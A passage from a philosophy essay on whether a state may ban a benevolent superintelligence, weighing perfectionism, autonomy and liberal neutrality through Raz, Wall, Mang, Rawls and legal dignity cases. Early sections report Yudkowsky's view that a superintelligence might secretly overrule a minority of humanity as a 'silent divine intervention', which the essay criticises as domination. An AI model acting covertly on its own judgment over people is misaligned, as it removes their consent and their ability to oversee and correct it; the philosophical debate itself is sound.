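Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Samuel that even a godlike intelligence should not decide for people what they want. He said human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, and are "not an external truth" that a machine could look up. That reason is not decisive, since a machine might understand people's emotions better than they do. But Bengio had a second reason. When Samuel asked about Yudkowsky's idea of a machine that acts on what people would want if they knew more, he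 replied, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty." Similarly, a doctor needs her patient's consent even if she knows better than he does which operation he will be glad to have had.

Yudkowsky disagrees with Bengio about this. He told Samuel that he would broadly accept a superintelligence making grave decisions, even about dropping a bomb, if 80 per cent of humanity would be 80 per cent coherent in wanting it, given everything the machine knew. He suggested that it might best act as a "silent divine intervention", so that nobody had to choose whether to obey a machine that knew better. Zhou reports a similar view from the essayist Scott Alexander, who thinks people should ask a perfectly wise and kind machine to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

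The argument behind this is serious, because people who would die in a war have more at stake than people who would like to be consulted about a decision that would prevent it. Zhou objects that nobody has a single will for a machine to work out. He describes each person and each society as a coalition of wills struggling for control, so any permanent settlement makes some of them permanent losers. Yudkowsky's threshold partly answers this, because the machine would not act where people's wishes stayed divided. But it would still overrule up to a fifth of humanity, who might never find out. Whether such rule would be wrong even if it served them well is a question about domination, which does not depend on any view of the good life.

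Chang and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. If the nun's choice is truly hard, then knowing more would not tell her what to want, and a machine of the kind Yudkowsky describes would have no answer to act on. They disagree about decisions in which one option is better. People do not make themselves who they are by choosing between a safe bridge and an unsafe one, so it would be sensible to rely on the machine for many of these decisions. This reasoning does not apply to a country's decisions about whom to admit or what to teach its children.

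### When people cannot understand the options

All this assumes that people could understand the options if the machine presented them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, tests that assumption with a parable. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what success would look like by the ants' own standards. In several imaginary memoirs, the human servants describe different arrangements, each flawed in some way.

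In one of the memoirs, a fungus is killing the colonies. The humans know what it is from studying infectious disease, but they may only inform the ants, not act. They can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection to them, so the ants die. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest and never develop an antifungal. In a third, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which the ants hold sacred. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and do not know what a planet is. In the last, a council of experts guesses what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly.

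Conitzer wants to show that aligning a superintelligence is harder than researchers assume, and he takes no position on what makes life good. But in his parable, the more strictly the humans limit themselves to what the ants can understand and approve, the more ants die. When the humans drop that restriction, the ants fare much better but no longer have any say in what happens to them. Bengio's sovereignty would be worth little to people in the ants' position, since they could consent only to things they did not understand.

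People may never be in that position. Conitzer considers whether a superintelligence might go only a little beyond human understanding, so that people could still usefully weigh in on decisions after enough study and with its help. He doubts it, noting that physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after developing it. However, people already vote on vaccines and interest rates that few of them understand in detail. They can judge the results and dismiss whoever made the decision. People who could switch off or overrule a superintelligence would therefore be much better placed than the ants, which have no such power.

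### A machine that holds back

Perhaps a truly benevolent superintelligence would avoid this problem by doing less. Samuel mentions the theologian John Hick, who considered why a good and all-powerful God would let people suffer and make mistakes. Hick answered that people can develop a moral character only if they are free, and that God therefore keeps an "epistemic distance", staying far enough out of sight that they can live as though he were not there. A girl whose father never leaves the room, for example, does not find out whether she would have been honest without him. A superintelligence might likewise stop asteroids and cure children's cancers, but leave mathematics and politics to people.

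The machine stays out of sight in both Hick's version and Yudkowsky's silent intervention. But in Hick's version people really do settle their own affairs, sometimes badly, whereas in Yudkowsky's they only believe they do while the machine settles the important ones.

Striving would clearly still count, in one sense, if a machine could help people but deliberately held back. A student who proves Pythagoras's theorem by herself has really proved it, even though her teacher could have shown her the proof and chose not to. Her work was difficult and it competently caused the result, so it meets Bradford's conditions. A boy whose father lets him win at chess does not meet them, because his moves did not cause the victory. People would likewise keep their achievements if a machine withheld hints, but not if it secretly arranged for them to succeed. Suits made a related point about mountaineers,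 who would refuse to take an escalator to the summit even if there was one.

But the student's proof adds nothing to mathematics. If the machine already has the cure and withholds it, the scientist is in the student's position, except that people are dying while she works. Critics of Hick have long complained that the world contains far more suffering than anyone needs in order to grow. Believers can reply that God may have reasons people cannot see, but the makers of a machine could hardly say that to a patient's family.

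A benevolent superintelligence could not withhold a cure so that a scientist could find it herself. By assumption it reliably helps people with what they ask for, and patients will ask for the cure. It can let the scientist work unaided if she wants, but it cannot refuse a patient for her sake. Restraint can therefore let a person do her own crossword, write her own novel and perhaps get her whole education without help, but it cannot preserve her role as the one who cures the disease. Even a problem that harms no one may not stay open. If one mathematician asks the superintelligence to leave a famous conjecture alone and another asks it for the proof, the conjecture is no longer open for anyone once the second publishes. To keep it open, mathematicians would have to agree not to ask for the proof, as athletes agree not to take drugs.

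It also matters who decides on the restraint. A reader who asks her friends not to give away the ending of a book is making a choice about her own life. If citizens voted to keep certain questions for themselves, they would be governing themselves collectively. But if the machine decided which problems people were fit to solve, people would be like pupils who could never leave school, and their freedom would depend on the machine's judgment.

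### Which goods would be lost

However people used a benevolent superintelligence, they would largely lose the chance to do difficult intellectual work that others depend on and could not get more easily elsewhere. Restraint could not bring most of this good back, because someone would usually have to go without help. The first premise is therefore true of this good. The second is also plausible, but where others depend on the work because of illness or danger, people have reason to regret the loss but hardly any reason to preserve the illness or danger.

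Striving and achievement in general would survive in a changed form. People could still learn languages, raise children, climb mountains and write books that a machine could have written better. They would have chosen more of the difficulties in their lives, as amateur athletes already do. The loss is modest for Hurka, who finds real value in games, but larger for Danaher and Nyholm, who care about the output. A defender of the ban who relies on Hurka to show that achievement is good for everyone must also accept that much of it would remain.

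The effect of a benevolent superintelligence on self-rule would depend on how people used it and whether they could overrule it. Its intelligence alone would not force a woman to let it choose her vocation, or a parliament to let it write the laws. But people would be strongly tempted to defer to it, because its advice would nearly always be good. After following that advice for thirty years, they might no longer be able to judge when to refuse it.

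## When perfectionists allow the state to coerce

Someone can believe that the state should promote good lives and that superintelligence would deprive people of useful work and some of their judgment, yet still oppose a ban. Most perfectionists writing today would rather have the state pay for good things than forbid bad ones. Their reasons differ, and some leave room for a ban.

### Raz on what autonomy requires

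Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal philosopher, gave the most influential account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Textbooks call him a perfectionist, though he eventually rejected the label, according to the British Academy's memoir. He starts from personal autonomy, which means being part author of one's own life by choosing among worthwhile options. Raz thinks that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", so a man gains nothing by freely choosing a career in fraud. He concludes that the state need not protect worthless options and may even try to eliminate repugnant ones.

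To use this against superintelligence, a defender of the ban would have to show that using one is a worthless option. Using it to avoid ever making another decision for oneself might be worthless. But the same machine would also offer a cure for blindness or a patient tutor in Greek, and a ban would remove those options too. The philosopher David Lewis called this a mixture problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) notes.

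Autonomy also needs an adequate range of worthwhile options. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food and water, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. He is not autonomous because nothing he decides matters much. Raz also imagines a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night. She is not autonomous either, because she can think only about staying alive.

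Raz's requirement that people have an adequate range of options counts against both superintelligence and a ban on it, for different people. A critic of superintelligence could say that it would leave everyone like Raz's man in the pit, comfortable but choosing only trivial things such as lunch, while the machine settled whatever mattered. But a woman whose multiple sclerosis keeps her in two rooms already has few choices, and a cure developed by superintelligence might give her far more than the machine took away.

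How strongly it counts depends on what range of options is adequate. Raz's test is whether people have options that let them use, throughout their lives, the capacities they have an innate drive to use. They need to move about, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, objects that the Old Order Amish pass this test, although their community offers its members few ways to live. If the Amish pass, so would people who sang, gardened and brought up children while a machine did the research. A defender of the ban could set a higher standard, but a world under the ban would still have dull jobs and early deaths, so it might not meet that standard either.

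Wall adds that people need control over their lives as well as satisfaction. He describes someone who always gets what she would have chosen but never gets to choose. A superintelligence that arranged everything by guessing people's wishes would put them in her position, whereas one that waited for instructions would not.

### Options that nobody can keep alive alone

Raz next argues that most worthwhile options depend on shared social practices. Nobody can be a barrister without courts or a surgeon without hospitals, and even marriage needs a society that recognises it. A government that cares about autonomy must therefore support these practices, and Raz warns that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture".

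This part of his theory helps defenders of a ban most. Suppose a young woman wants to be a physician and would never consult a superintelligence. If everyone else takes their symptoms to one, the teaching hospitals will close, and she will have no senior colleagues to learn from and no patients to treat. Her refusal cannot save the profession. She could fairly say that other people's free choices had taken away the life she wanted.

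However, Raz requires only that she have an adequate range of options, which need not include today's. The handloom weavers lost their trade too, and new occupations replaced it. Wall thinks this answer overlooks people who have already built their lives around something. He gives the example of a man who has organised his life around a family farm that is no longer profitable. Farming has become what Wall calls a vital option for him, one he needs to go on living the life he has chosen. An environment that supports autonomy therefore has a "conservative dimension", which counts against very rapid change.

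But Wall distinguishes the farmer's interest in keeping his farm from a claim to keep it, which he has only if his interest is weighty enough to justify the burdens that protecting it would put on others. Protecting family farms might make milk more expensive, but people would die if medical research were reserved for humans, and few researchers have an interest weighty enough to justify that. Besides, an option is vital only to those who have already invested in it, so the farmer's argument would more easily justify introducing superintelligence slowly, over the length of a career, than banning it permanently.

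Raz also thought autonomy was especially important in industrial societies, where technologies change fast and people must keep adapting to new kinds of work. Polanowska-Sygulska (2025) asks whether he would still defend this view with the same conviction. If a superintelligence supplied everyone's needs, nobody would have to retrain for new work, and one of Raz's reasons for valuing autonomy would no longer apply. A defender of the ban who relies on Raz must then explain why people should preserve an ideal suited to industrial societies, perhaps by arguing that its value never depended on industrial conditions.

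### Why Raz reserves coercion for harm

So far the argument permits a government to support good options and discourage bad ones, but Raz limits how it may do so. In his chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), he reconciles perfectionism with the harm principle by recommending that the state look after the conditions for autonomy and use coercion only to prevent harm.

But Raz understands harm more broadly than Mill does. He counts loss of autonomy as harm, and he allows the state to coerce people to prevent harm to themselves as well as to others. He also thinks that people can harm others by withholding what they owe them, and that governments owe their citizens an adequate range of options. His view would therefore rule out a ban whose only purpose was to stop people from being idle, even if idleness is bad, but it could allow a ban that preserved an adequate range of options, because a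 company that released a superintelligence would be harming people much as a polluter does.

Whether Raz's principle supports the ban then depends on a forecast of how many worthwhile options people would still have with superintelligence. The forecast must also count the options that the ban would destroy. A man who dies at fifty of a disease the machine would have cured loses every option he would have had at sixty. Since people would still have art, sport, friendship and politics with a benevolent superintelligence, Raz's principle probably counts against the ban. It would support the ban if people gave up those things too, and let the machine choose their friends and write their laws.

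Raz gives two reasons for being wary of coercion, and neither applies neatly to a ban on superintelligence. One is that criminal penalties invade autonomy in every part of life, since a prisoner loses his work, his family life and his afternoons in the park. *The Limits of Law* replies that many penalties restrict people much less. The footballer Jermaine Pennant, for example, played in England's top division with an electronic tag while serving a sentence for drink-driving. A superintelligence ban might threaten builders with long prison terms, but there would be few builders, and they could avoid prison by building something else. Would-be users would face no penalty, so the ban would harm them mainly by removing the option of using a superintelligence.

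Raz's other reason is that coercion insults people even when it does them little harm. Many smokers would resent a fine more than they resent tobacco tax, even if the fine took less money from them each year. Raz's explanation is that coercion usually takes away people's options or distorts their decisions, so by social convention it has come to express contempt for them even when it does neither. *The Limits of Law* objects that such a convention might be hard to limit to certain laws. It is not obvious why people should see contempt in a law against harmless vice but not in a law against theft.

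Raz can answer that the law against theft gives autonomy back to the victims, whereas a law against harmless vice only takes it away. But the encyclopedia compares removing some bad options to a tree surgeon cutting off branches for the health of the tree. Heavy gamblers may lose the families and careers they care about more, so removing the option to gamble might leave them with more control over their lives. Wall similarly describes "enticing" options, which draw people off the paths they had meant to follow.

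Superintelligence could well be enticing in this way. A student who means to work out her own essay may give in and ask the machine one night, then again the next, until she no longer tries. A ban would help her keep to her plan, but it would not help her brother keep to his, because he decided after calm thought that he would rather have the answers and spend the time fishing.

### How far other perfectionists would go

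George Sher has fewer qualms than Raz about government influence. He holds that activities are good when they realise broad capacities that people share, and that a government may promote them. Some object that taxes and rewards manipulate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sher replies that no government can avoid shaping its citizens' preferences or giving them incentives, so doing this on purpose rather than by accident does not further diminish their autonomy. This reply works better for a tax on machine-written novels or a prize for human ones than for a prison sentence, because a state can avoid threatening people with prison over how they live. Sher has no principle that excludes the ban, but the legal rights he relies on to keep perfectionist governments from abusing their power might well exclude it.

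Thomas Hurka's theory makes coercion a matter of calculation, because it tells people to pursue the greatest development of human capacities, for everyone and at all times. Hurka regards coercion as a clumsy way of doing this, plausibly, since a law that makes someone attend a concert cannot make them listen. He thinks forbidding a worthless activity is less objectionable than compelling a good one, because people can still choose among the remaining activities. That favours a ban on superintelligence over, say, compulsory mathematics. But Hurka also values choice partly because a person who chooses rejects some options as well as realising others. Under a ban, a novelist who writes her book unaided has not turned down a superintelligence's help, so her choice has less value on his view.

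Whether Hurka's theory supports the ban depends on the ban's total effect on human abilities. If reliance on machines would stunt those abilities for thousands of years, that would carry enormous weight, because the theory counts all times. The abilities that people lose by dying early or growing senile would also count, in every generation under the ban. Since Hurka thinks games can develop people's abilities too, the total probably favours allowing the machine, but a pessimist about what people would do with their leisure could accept his theory and reach the opposite conclusion.

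Wall is the most willing of these writers to discount the harm of coercion. He thinks that a wrongful restriction by a spouse or an employer damages a person's options more than a natural obstacle would, because it sours a relationship that matters to her. Most people's relations with their government are impersonal, so he regards the extra damage from an unjust law as "vanishingly small". On this view, a patient under the ban is in nearly the same position as one who lived before anyone invented superintelligence, which is little comfort to her because she objects to losing the cure.

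Wall also suggests that when reason cannot rank two ideals of the good, the state should support neither over the other. In *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024), he makes a perfectionist case for neutrality in only some spheres of life, and discusses religion, language and speech. If a life of unaided effort and a life of machine-assisted leisure are both good and reason cannot rank them, then under his neutrality principle the state should not ban superintelligence in order to favour effort. A defender of the ban must claim that the assisted life is worse, whether the user is thoughtful or lazy.

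Franz Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, tries to justify state promotion of the good life with judgments that every reasonable person should accept. He therefore says only that human relationships, art or knowledge are good for "most, if not all, people", which allows for a hermit who rightly has no use for company. In his view, the state may spend taxes on such goods if it promotes everyone's welfare in a reasonably fair way, and if each type of policy is of considerable and undeniable importance to the public. The hermit's taxes help fund a community centre, but he also benefits from a publicly funded library. Taxation is coercive, but Mang calls this coercion indirect because it leaves people free to live as they like. He contrasts a publicly funded museum with a law that would imprison adults who refused to take a three-year art course.

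A good-life ban would almost certainly fail by Mang's standards. He prefers non-coercive measures even against hard drugs, which he considers seriously harmful to most people. A ban would deprive everyone of superintelligence, though its defenders might say that it coerces only the builders. People who needed the cures superintelligence could provide would lose far more than those who merely enjoyed the thought of human discovery, and preserving human discovery would not compensate those who died without the cures.

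Matthew Kramer, in *Liberalism with Excellence*, thinks governments may subsidise excellence for a different reason. He wants people to have warranted self-respect, a well-grounded sense of their own worth, and thinks living in a society of real accomplishment helps give it to them. He criticises perfectionists such as Raz and Sher for wanting to improve citizens. As Tahzib reports, Kramer compares them to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. A ban intended to keep people industrious would be open to the same criticism, and it would also be backed by the threat of prison.

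Still, Kramer's theory gives a reason for concern about superintelligence, because citizens might have less reason to take pride in their society if all the great discoveries came from a machine. The natural response would be to subsidize human orchestras and athletes. Reiff (2022), in *Neutrality and Excellence*, argues that liberals can defend such subsidies without becoming perfectionists, which makes the subsidies easier to justify than a ban.

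Tahzib, who thinks the state must promote good lives, replies that a state doing its duty is not meddling. The measures he has in mind include support for the arts and taxes on gambling and drugs. If grants and schools failed to protect striving, a government with such a duty could not just give up. But Tahzib also holds that laws must be justifiable to all reasonable citizens, because this makes a kind of friendship possible among them. A reasonable man whose mother has dementia could reject a law that withheld her cure to keep other people striving, so a ban on superintelligence would probably fail Tahzib's test.

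That result depends on how firmly Tahzib's theory protects individuals. He later built a full theory of justice on Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. *A perfectionist original position?* (2024) questions whether his version can firmly secure equal basic liberties. If it cannot, a majority devoted to human excellence might be freer to impose a ban than Tahzib intends.

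### Two cases in which dignity outweighed consent

Meir Dan-Cohen, a legal philosopher, thinks the criminal law should protect human dignity, even where nobody suffers harm and everyone consents. *The Limits of Law* describes his example, the American case State v. Brown. On the assumed facts, a woman asked her husband to beat her whenever she drank, as a cure for her alcoholism, and he did. Dan-Cohen thinks the court was right to convict him, even if she had consented and the beatings would have done her good, because beating someone expresses disrespect whatever the parties intend. Two better-known cases, before a United Nations committee and the European Court of Justice, show how far this idea reaches in practice.

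Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living in the early 1990s by letting customers in discotheques throw him onto an air bed. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these events. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors must maintain. It also held that using a disabled man as a projectile violated his dignity, even though he wore protective clothing, took part willingly and was paid.

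Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the main international treaty on civil and political rights. He said there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity meant having a job. In Wackenheim v. France (2002), the Committee considered only whether the ban discriminated against him. It found no violation because it accepted that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism since only they could be thrown, and that France had acted to protect public order, which involved considerations of dignity. The decision allowed France to keep the ban but did not require other countries to ban the practice.

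In the second case, a company called Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser beams at sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. The city forbade Omega to run games in which people shot at human targets, calling this "playing at killing". Nobody was hurt and everyone had paid to take part. Omega, which used British equipment, complained that the order restricted the European freedom to trade in services. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against Omega, holding that Germany could restrict that freedom to protect human dignity as understood in its own constitution, even if other member states did not object to the game. It also found the order proportionate, because the city had forbidden only the version with human targets.

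Both rulings somewhat help the defender of a good-life ban, because they show that liberal democracies sometimes forbid what consenting adults do together on grounds that Mill would have rejected. But the forbidden activities gave people an evening's amusement. The person harmed most was a man who lost his job, a loss serious enough that he spent years fighting the ban. Many people would die as a result of a ban on superintelligence, and neither court had to decide whether dignity could justify that.

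The indignity in those cases was also of a different kind. In the discotheque, one person treated another as a thing to throw, and in the laserdrome, players pretended to kill each other, but a woman who asks a machine to explain her blood test treats nobody badly. According to Dan-Cohen, an act gets its insulting meaning from the contempt that acts of its type usually express. Asking for help has no history of expressing contempt, but ruling people without giving them a say does. The dignity cases therefore support a law against handing government over to a machine better than one against building the machine. The law against handing over government would also be narrow, like the Bonn order, which still allowed Omega to let people shoot at fixed targets.

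### Whether anything milder would work

If narrower laws or non-coercive measures could protect striving, achievement and self-rule, the fourth premise of the case for the ban is false. Perfectionists have proposed many such measures. In *Social Promotion of Meaningful Work as a Project of Democratising Society*, Osawa (2022) argues that the state should promote meaningful work, partly because people who share in running their workplace learn to take part in politics. Proposals like this assume that employers still need workers. With a superintelligence available, a government could pay people to run a furniture factory together, and they might learn a good deal about politics from it, but they would know that nobody needed the furniture they made.

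Striving and most kinds of achievement would be fairly easy to protect. Chess federations already forbid players to use computers during a game, and the same rule could apply to novels, proofs or bridge designs entered for a prize. Cheating might even become rarer, because a benevolent superintelligence does not deceive people and so could hardly help a player who had promised to play alone. Schools could teach children to do hard things unaided, and governments could pay adults to continue. Some people would still spend their days being entertained, but a ban would not make them strive, since many people already avoid striving without superintelligence.

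The obvious way to protect self-rule is to reserve certain offices for human beings. The law could require that judges, jurors, ministers and members of parliament be human, and that they make some decisions without the machine's advice. This is coercive, since it would stop a city from appointing a machine as mayor, but it would still allow the machine's cures. However, if the machine could tell more reliably than a jury who had committed a murder, keeping it out of the courtroom would send innocent people to prison. A sensible legislature would let it examine the evidence and let people decide questions that more knowledge does not settle, such as how much mercy to show.

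Officials in reserved offices may sign whatever the machine drafts. Airlines face a smaller version of this problem with autopilots, so they have pilots practise flying by hand. The state could likewise require officials to give their own reasons before seeing the machine's, and voters could practise making decisions in local assemblies where mistakes would do little harm. Nobody knows whether such exercises would keep a whole population capable of governing itself for a century. But they target the actual danger, deference to the machine, and would sacrifice far less than a ban.

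No measure milder than a ban could preserve the good of doing difficult intellectual work that others depend on. A grant would pay the scientist's salary but would not make the patients need her. Reserving medical research for humans would make them need her again, but only by denying them the machine's cure, so its effect on them would be the same as the ban's. The fourth premise is therefore true of this good, but this is also the good for which force is hardest to justify.

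Ordinary usefulness lies somewhere in between. Each family in a street might prefer to have the machine tutor its children and mend its roof, even if they would all rather live where neighbours asked one another for help. As with Raz's shared practices, no family can bring that about by itself. Laws much narrower than a ban could help. A country could reserve primary teaching for people. It could also suspend the machine's non-urgent services one day a week, much as Germany keeps most shops closed on Sundays, partly so that people are free at the same time. Such laws would make life less convenient, and children might learn a little less, but they need not lead to deaths.

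When each good is considered separately, then, the fourth premise is mostly false. Its defenders can still reply that the milder measures would not last. People who lived beside the machine would face its temptations every day, and they could repeal the Sunday law with one vote. Under a ban, there would be no machine to tempt them. Ulysses did not trust himself to resist the Sirens once he could hear them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast. But he made that choice only for himself, while a ban would also bind people who had never asked for it, and their children.

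The reply does show that the order of events matters. A government that released the machine before building the protections might find that its citizens no longer wanted them, and it could not easily return to a world without superintelligence. It could avoid this by setting up the reserved offices and the schools beforehand and testing whether people kept to them. That would justify a delay of some years, though more people would die with each year of delay.

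## The neutrality objection, and the reply that permission is not neutral either

Perfectionists who oppose a good-life ban mostly think it would sacrifice too much for what it protects. Many liberals would object however little it sacrificed. They think a legislature acts wrongly whenever it forbids something on the grounds that people live better without it, even if the legislature is right about how people should live.

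### Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben are two hypothetical citizens of a country whose parliament is debating the ban. Anna, a bookkeeper with rheumatoid arthritis, wants a cure and then an easy life, with a warm house, her sister's company and no need to work. She doesn't mind whether people or machines discover the cure or draft the tax code, as long as they do it well. Ben, a physics teacher, wants to live in a society where people make the discoveries and decisions. He would rather wait forty years for a cure found by people than get one from a machine next spring, even if he had arthritis himself.

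Under a ban, Anna goes on dealing with her arthritis and her invoices, perhaps for life. Under permission, Ben can still refuse to use the machine, go on teaching and do experiments for pleasure. But he loses the society he wanted to belong to, whether or not he uses the machine himself. His best pupils can no longer hope to discover something that nobody could have learned just by asking it, and the ministers he votes for mostly follow its advice.

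Anna needs only permission to use the machine herself, whereas Ben needs the law to stop her. Some liberals would say this settles the matter, since only Ben is claiming a say over the other's life. But people often want things that depend on their neighbours. Wanting to live in a quiet street is not oppressive, and most towns have rules about noise. Liberals therefore need an argument for why Ben's wish cannot justify a law, and they have several.

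### Reasons that Anna could accept

John Rawls began by asking why people like Anna and Ben disagree. His answer was the burdens of judgment, the ordinary obstacles that keep honest and careful people from agreeing. Mang lists six of them in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. The evidence is complex and conflicting. People who agree about what matters still give it different weights. Moral and political concepts are vague. People's different experiences lead them to weigh values differently. Both sides of a question often have different kinds of considerations in their favour. And a society cannot realise everything it cherishes, so it has to choose.

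Most of these burdens apply here. Anna and Ben both want sick people to get well and both admire Marie Curie, but Anna has lived with pain for twenty years and Ben has spent twenty years in a classroom, and they weigh cures against human discovery differently. The last burden is especially important because no country can have both the machine's cures and medicine developed entirely by humans.

Since such disagreement will not go away, Rawls (1997) asks in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* what citizens owe each other when they settle fundamental questions by law. Under his criterion of reciprocity, citizens should offer reasons that they reasonably think others might also accept as free and equal people, and not because they have been manipulated or dominated. Rawls remarks that being able to understand a reason is not enough, since the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why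 Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

Ben differs from Calvin, but his reason for the ban has the same defect. Anna understands that he finds human discovery noble, but unless she already shares his view of what life is for, she has no reason to accept that she should stay in pain for its sake. So if the ban is a fundamental question, Rawls's criterion rules out Ben's reason for it.

Casey (2025), writing in the natural-law tradition, objects that a Rawlsian constitution restricts public debate and political action on the matters it is most important to get right, including what helps people to flourish. Ben could add that if superintelligence would make human life pointless, it should dominate public debate. Rawls does allow that debate. His requirement covers judges, officials and candidates for office, and ordinary citizens when they ask themselves which laws they would enact, but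 not newspapers, churches or universities. Casey's complaint is fair with regard to political action, though. Even if Ben won most of the country over to his view, Rawls would not let the majority make a fundamental law on that basis.

### Respect for the people a law coerces

Charles Larmore defends neutrality by appealing to respect. A state can control people with threats, but people can also respond to reasons, and a state that relies on threats alone ignores this. So Larmore requires coercive principles to be "as justifiable to that person as they presumably are to us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*). A good-life ban fails this test for the engineer who faces prison for building the machine, if he does not share Ben's ideal. It also fails for Anna. She does not face prison, but the police would take the machine away if somebody built her one.

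This argument needs an account of whose objections count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism describes a problem with two possible standards. If an objector must have reflected critically on how to live, many people's views will not qualify, and the state may override them. If any sincere attempt to find meaning is enough, the principle also protects silly views, which fits badly with the idea that people deserve respect because they can respond to reasons. Anna has thought about little except how to live since her diagnosis, so she qualifies by either standard. Her nephew, who would like the machine because it could make him endless television, may qualify only by the lower one. Because a ban would bind Anna as well as her nephew, the problem does little to help the ban's defenders.

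Gerald Gaus set a stricter test. As Mang explains, Gaus thought a law was justified only if every rational and reflective citizen had a conclusive reason to accept it. Shared values are not enough. Smokers and non-smokers both value health, but they disagree about how much illness the pleasure of smoking is worth, so Gaus concluded that anti-smoking policies were unjustified. A good-life ban fails this test because even if Anna grants that human discovery has value, she has no conclusive reason to rank it above her hands.

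But very little passes Gaus's test. According to *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014), Jonathan Quong replied that people would agree only on abstractions, such as that everyone should have a fair share, and never on a law that specified the share. Gaus thought that much of what governments provide, including health care and schooling, was optional and might well fail the test. Someone who uses his test to reject the ban may therefore have to reject public hospitals too.

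In later work Gaus allowed people to accept the same law for entirely different reasons, including religious ones. This fits the present campaign against superintelligence, whose supporters include evangelicals, trade unionists and people who expect it to kill them. Anna has her own reason to join them if superintelligence is dangerous, but not if it is benevolent, and in that case there is no longer convergence on a ban.

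Permission is also the default under Gaus's test. If no law passes the test, people remain free to act, and permission does not have to pass it. Ben has no conclusive reason to accept superintelligence either, but his objection does not count as a veto because, on this view, permission coerces nobody.

### For Anna's sake or for Ben's

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong argues that perfectionist policy is paternalistic. A state that steers people towards better lives, he says, presumes that some of them cannot properly form and pursue a conception of the good for themselves, and so denies that they are moral equals. He applies this even to measures that force nobody, and a ban would be a much clearer case. Suppose a member of parliament tells Anna, a competent woman of 44, that with the machine she would stop working, lose interest in everything and be miserable within five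 years. He may be right, but he has still decided that she cannot be trusted with her own retirement.

Perfectionists reply that assuming people make mistakes is not an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the state assumes this whenever it enforces a disputed view of justice, and nobody thinks that taxpayers who lose an argument about fairness have lost their equal status. Similarly, a friend who takes a drunk man's car keys thinks poorly of his judgment but doesn't consider him an inferior. However, the drunk man will probably agree in the morning, whereas Anna has considered the warning while sober and rejected it, and the ban would disregard that.

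Being right would not be enough for the member of parliament either. In *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, Mang (2015) describes what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing what is good for someone gives you the right to command her. Anna's dentist knows more than she does about sugar but has no right to lock her kitchen cupboard. Mang rejects this as an argument for neutrality, but it shows that proving the second premise of the case for a ban, that these goods matter whether or not anyone wants them, does not establish the authority to impose one. It would also count against a superintelligence that claimed to rule because it knew best.

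Ben can avoid the charge of paternalism. He has no opinion on whether Anna can run her life, and he wants the ban because he and others want to live in a human society. But the ban would leave Anna without the use of her hands. Patten compares such cases to a town that builds an expensive lacrosse ground out of general taxes and builds nothing for anyone else. People who dislike lacrosse have to pay for other people's sport with money they needed for their own plans, and so lose a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good.

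Patten treats fairness as a weighty reason that other considerations can sometimes defeat, and he gives it more weight when a law touches something especially important to a person, such as her religion. Relief from constant pain surely counts as especially important. Patten's argument also supports Ben to some extent, because permission would reduce Ben's opportunity to live by his own conception of the good.

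### Neutrality as a precaution

Clarke worries more about perfectionist rulers imposing a true ideal of the good life than about the common objection that they may impose a false one. If God exists and requires a certain kind of worship, for example, then every life without it is badly impaired, and a government whose job is to promote good lives has a reason to force people into church. More generally, living well might matter more than letting people choose how to live. Nobody knows whether the good is like this, because the truth about religion, sex and the value of autonomy is unsettled.

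Clarke therefore recommends reversing Pascal's wager. Pascal advised people to bet on God because they would lose little if he did not exist and gain everything if he did. Clarke advises societies to bet on neutrality, because a neutral state will not act on the good if it turns out to justify oppression, and will only miss the benefits of some perfectionist policies if it turns out to be harmless. He thinks that is an acceptable loss.

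His argument gives Anna a reason to fear the principle behind the ban as well as the ban itself. If human effort is worth enough to justify withholding her cure, it is probably worth enough to justify forbidding early retirement or confiscating inheritances that let people be idle. Ben may want none of these laws, but he would have helped establish a reason for them that later governments could use.

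But the wager works only if neutrality risks little, and defenders of the ban deny that it does. They think a neutral state would let superintelligence destroy much of what makes life worth living, for every later generation. If they might be right, either bet could end terribly, and caution alone is not a reason to prefer one. Clarke says his argument needs only the premise that a perfectionist state is more likely than a neutral one to oppress people. That may be true, but it doesn't address Ben's fear of a comfortable decline in which nobody oppresses anyone.

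### Comparing the two policies

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a ban takes sides while permission leaves people alone. Whether that is true depends on which of the three senses of neutrality is meant.

Banning superintelligence for the sake of the good life violates neutrality of justification, but permitting it need not. Parliament might permit it because it can find no neutral reason to forbid it, or because superintelligence might help us stay alive and well, which people of nearly every creed want. But a legislator who votes to permit it because she thinks work is drudgery and leisure is the proper way to live violates neutrality just as Ben does by supporting a ban.

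The result is much the same under neutrality of aim. The ban is not neutral in aim, because its supporters want to preserve Ben's way of life. Permission is neutral in aim if ministers grant it to treat arthritis, but not if they grant it so that citizens will learn to relax.

Both policies badly fail neutrality of effect. The ban makes the life of health and ease that Anna wants far harder to attain, and permission makes the human society that Ben wants close to impossible.

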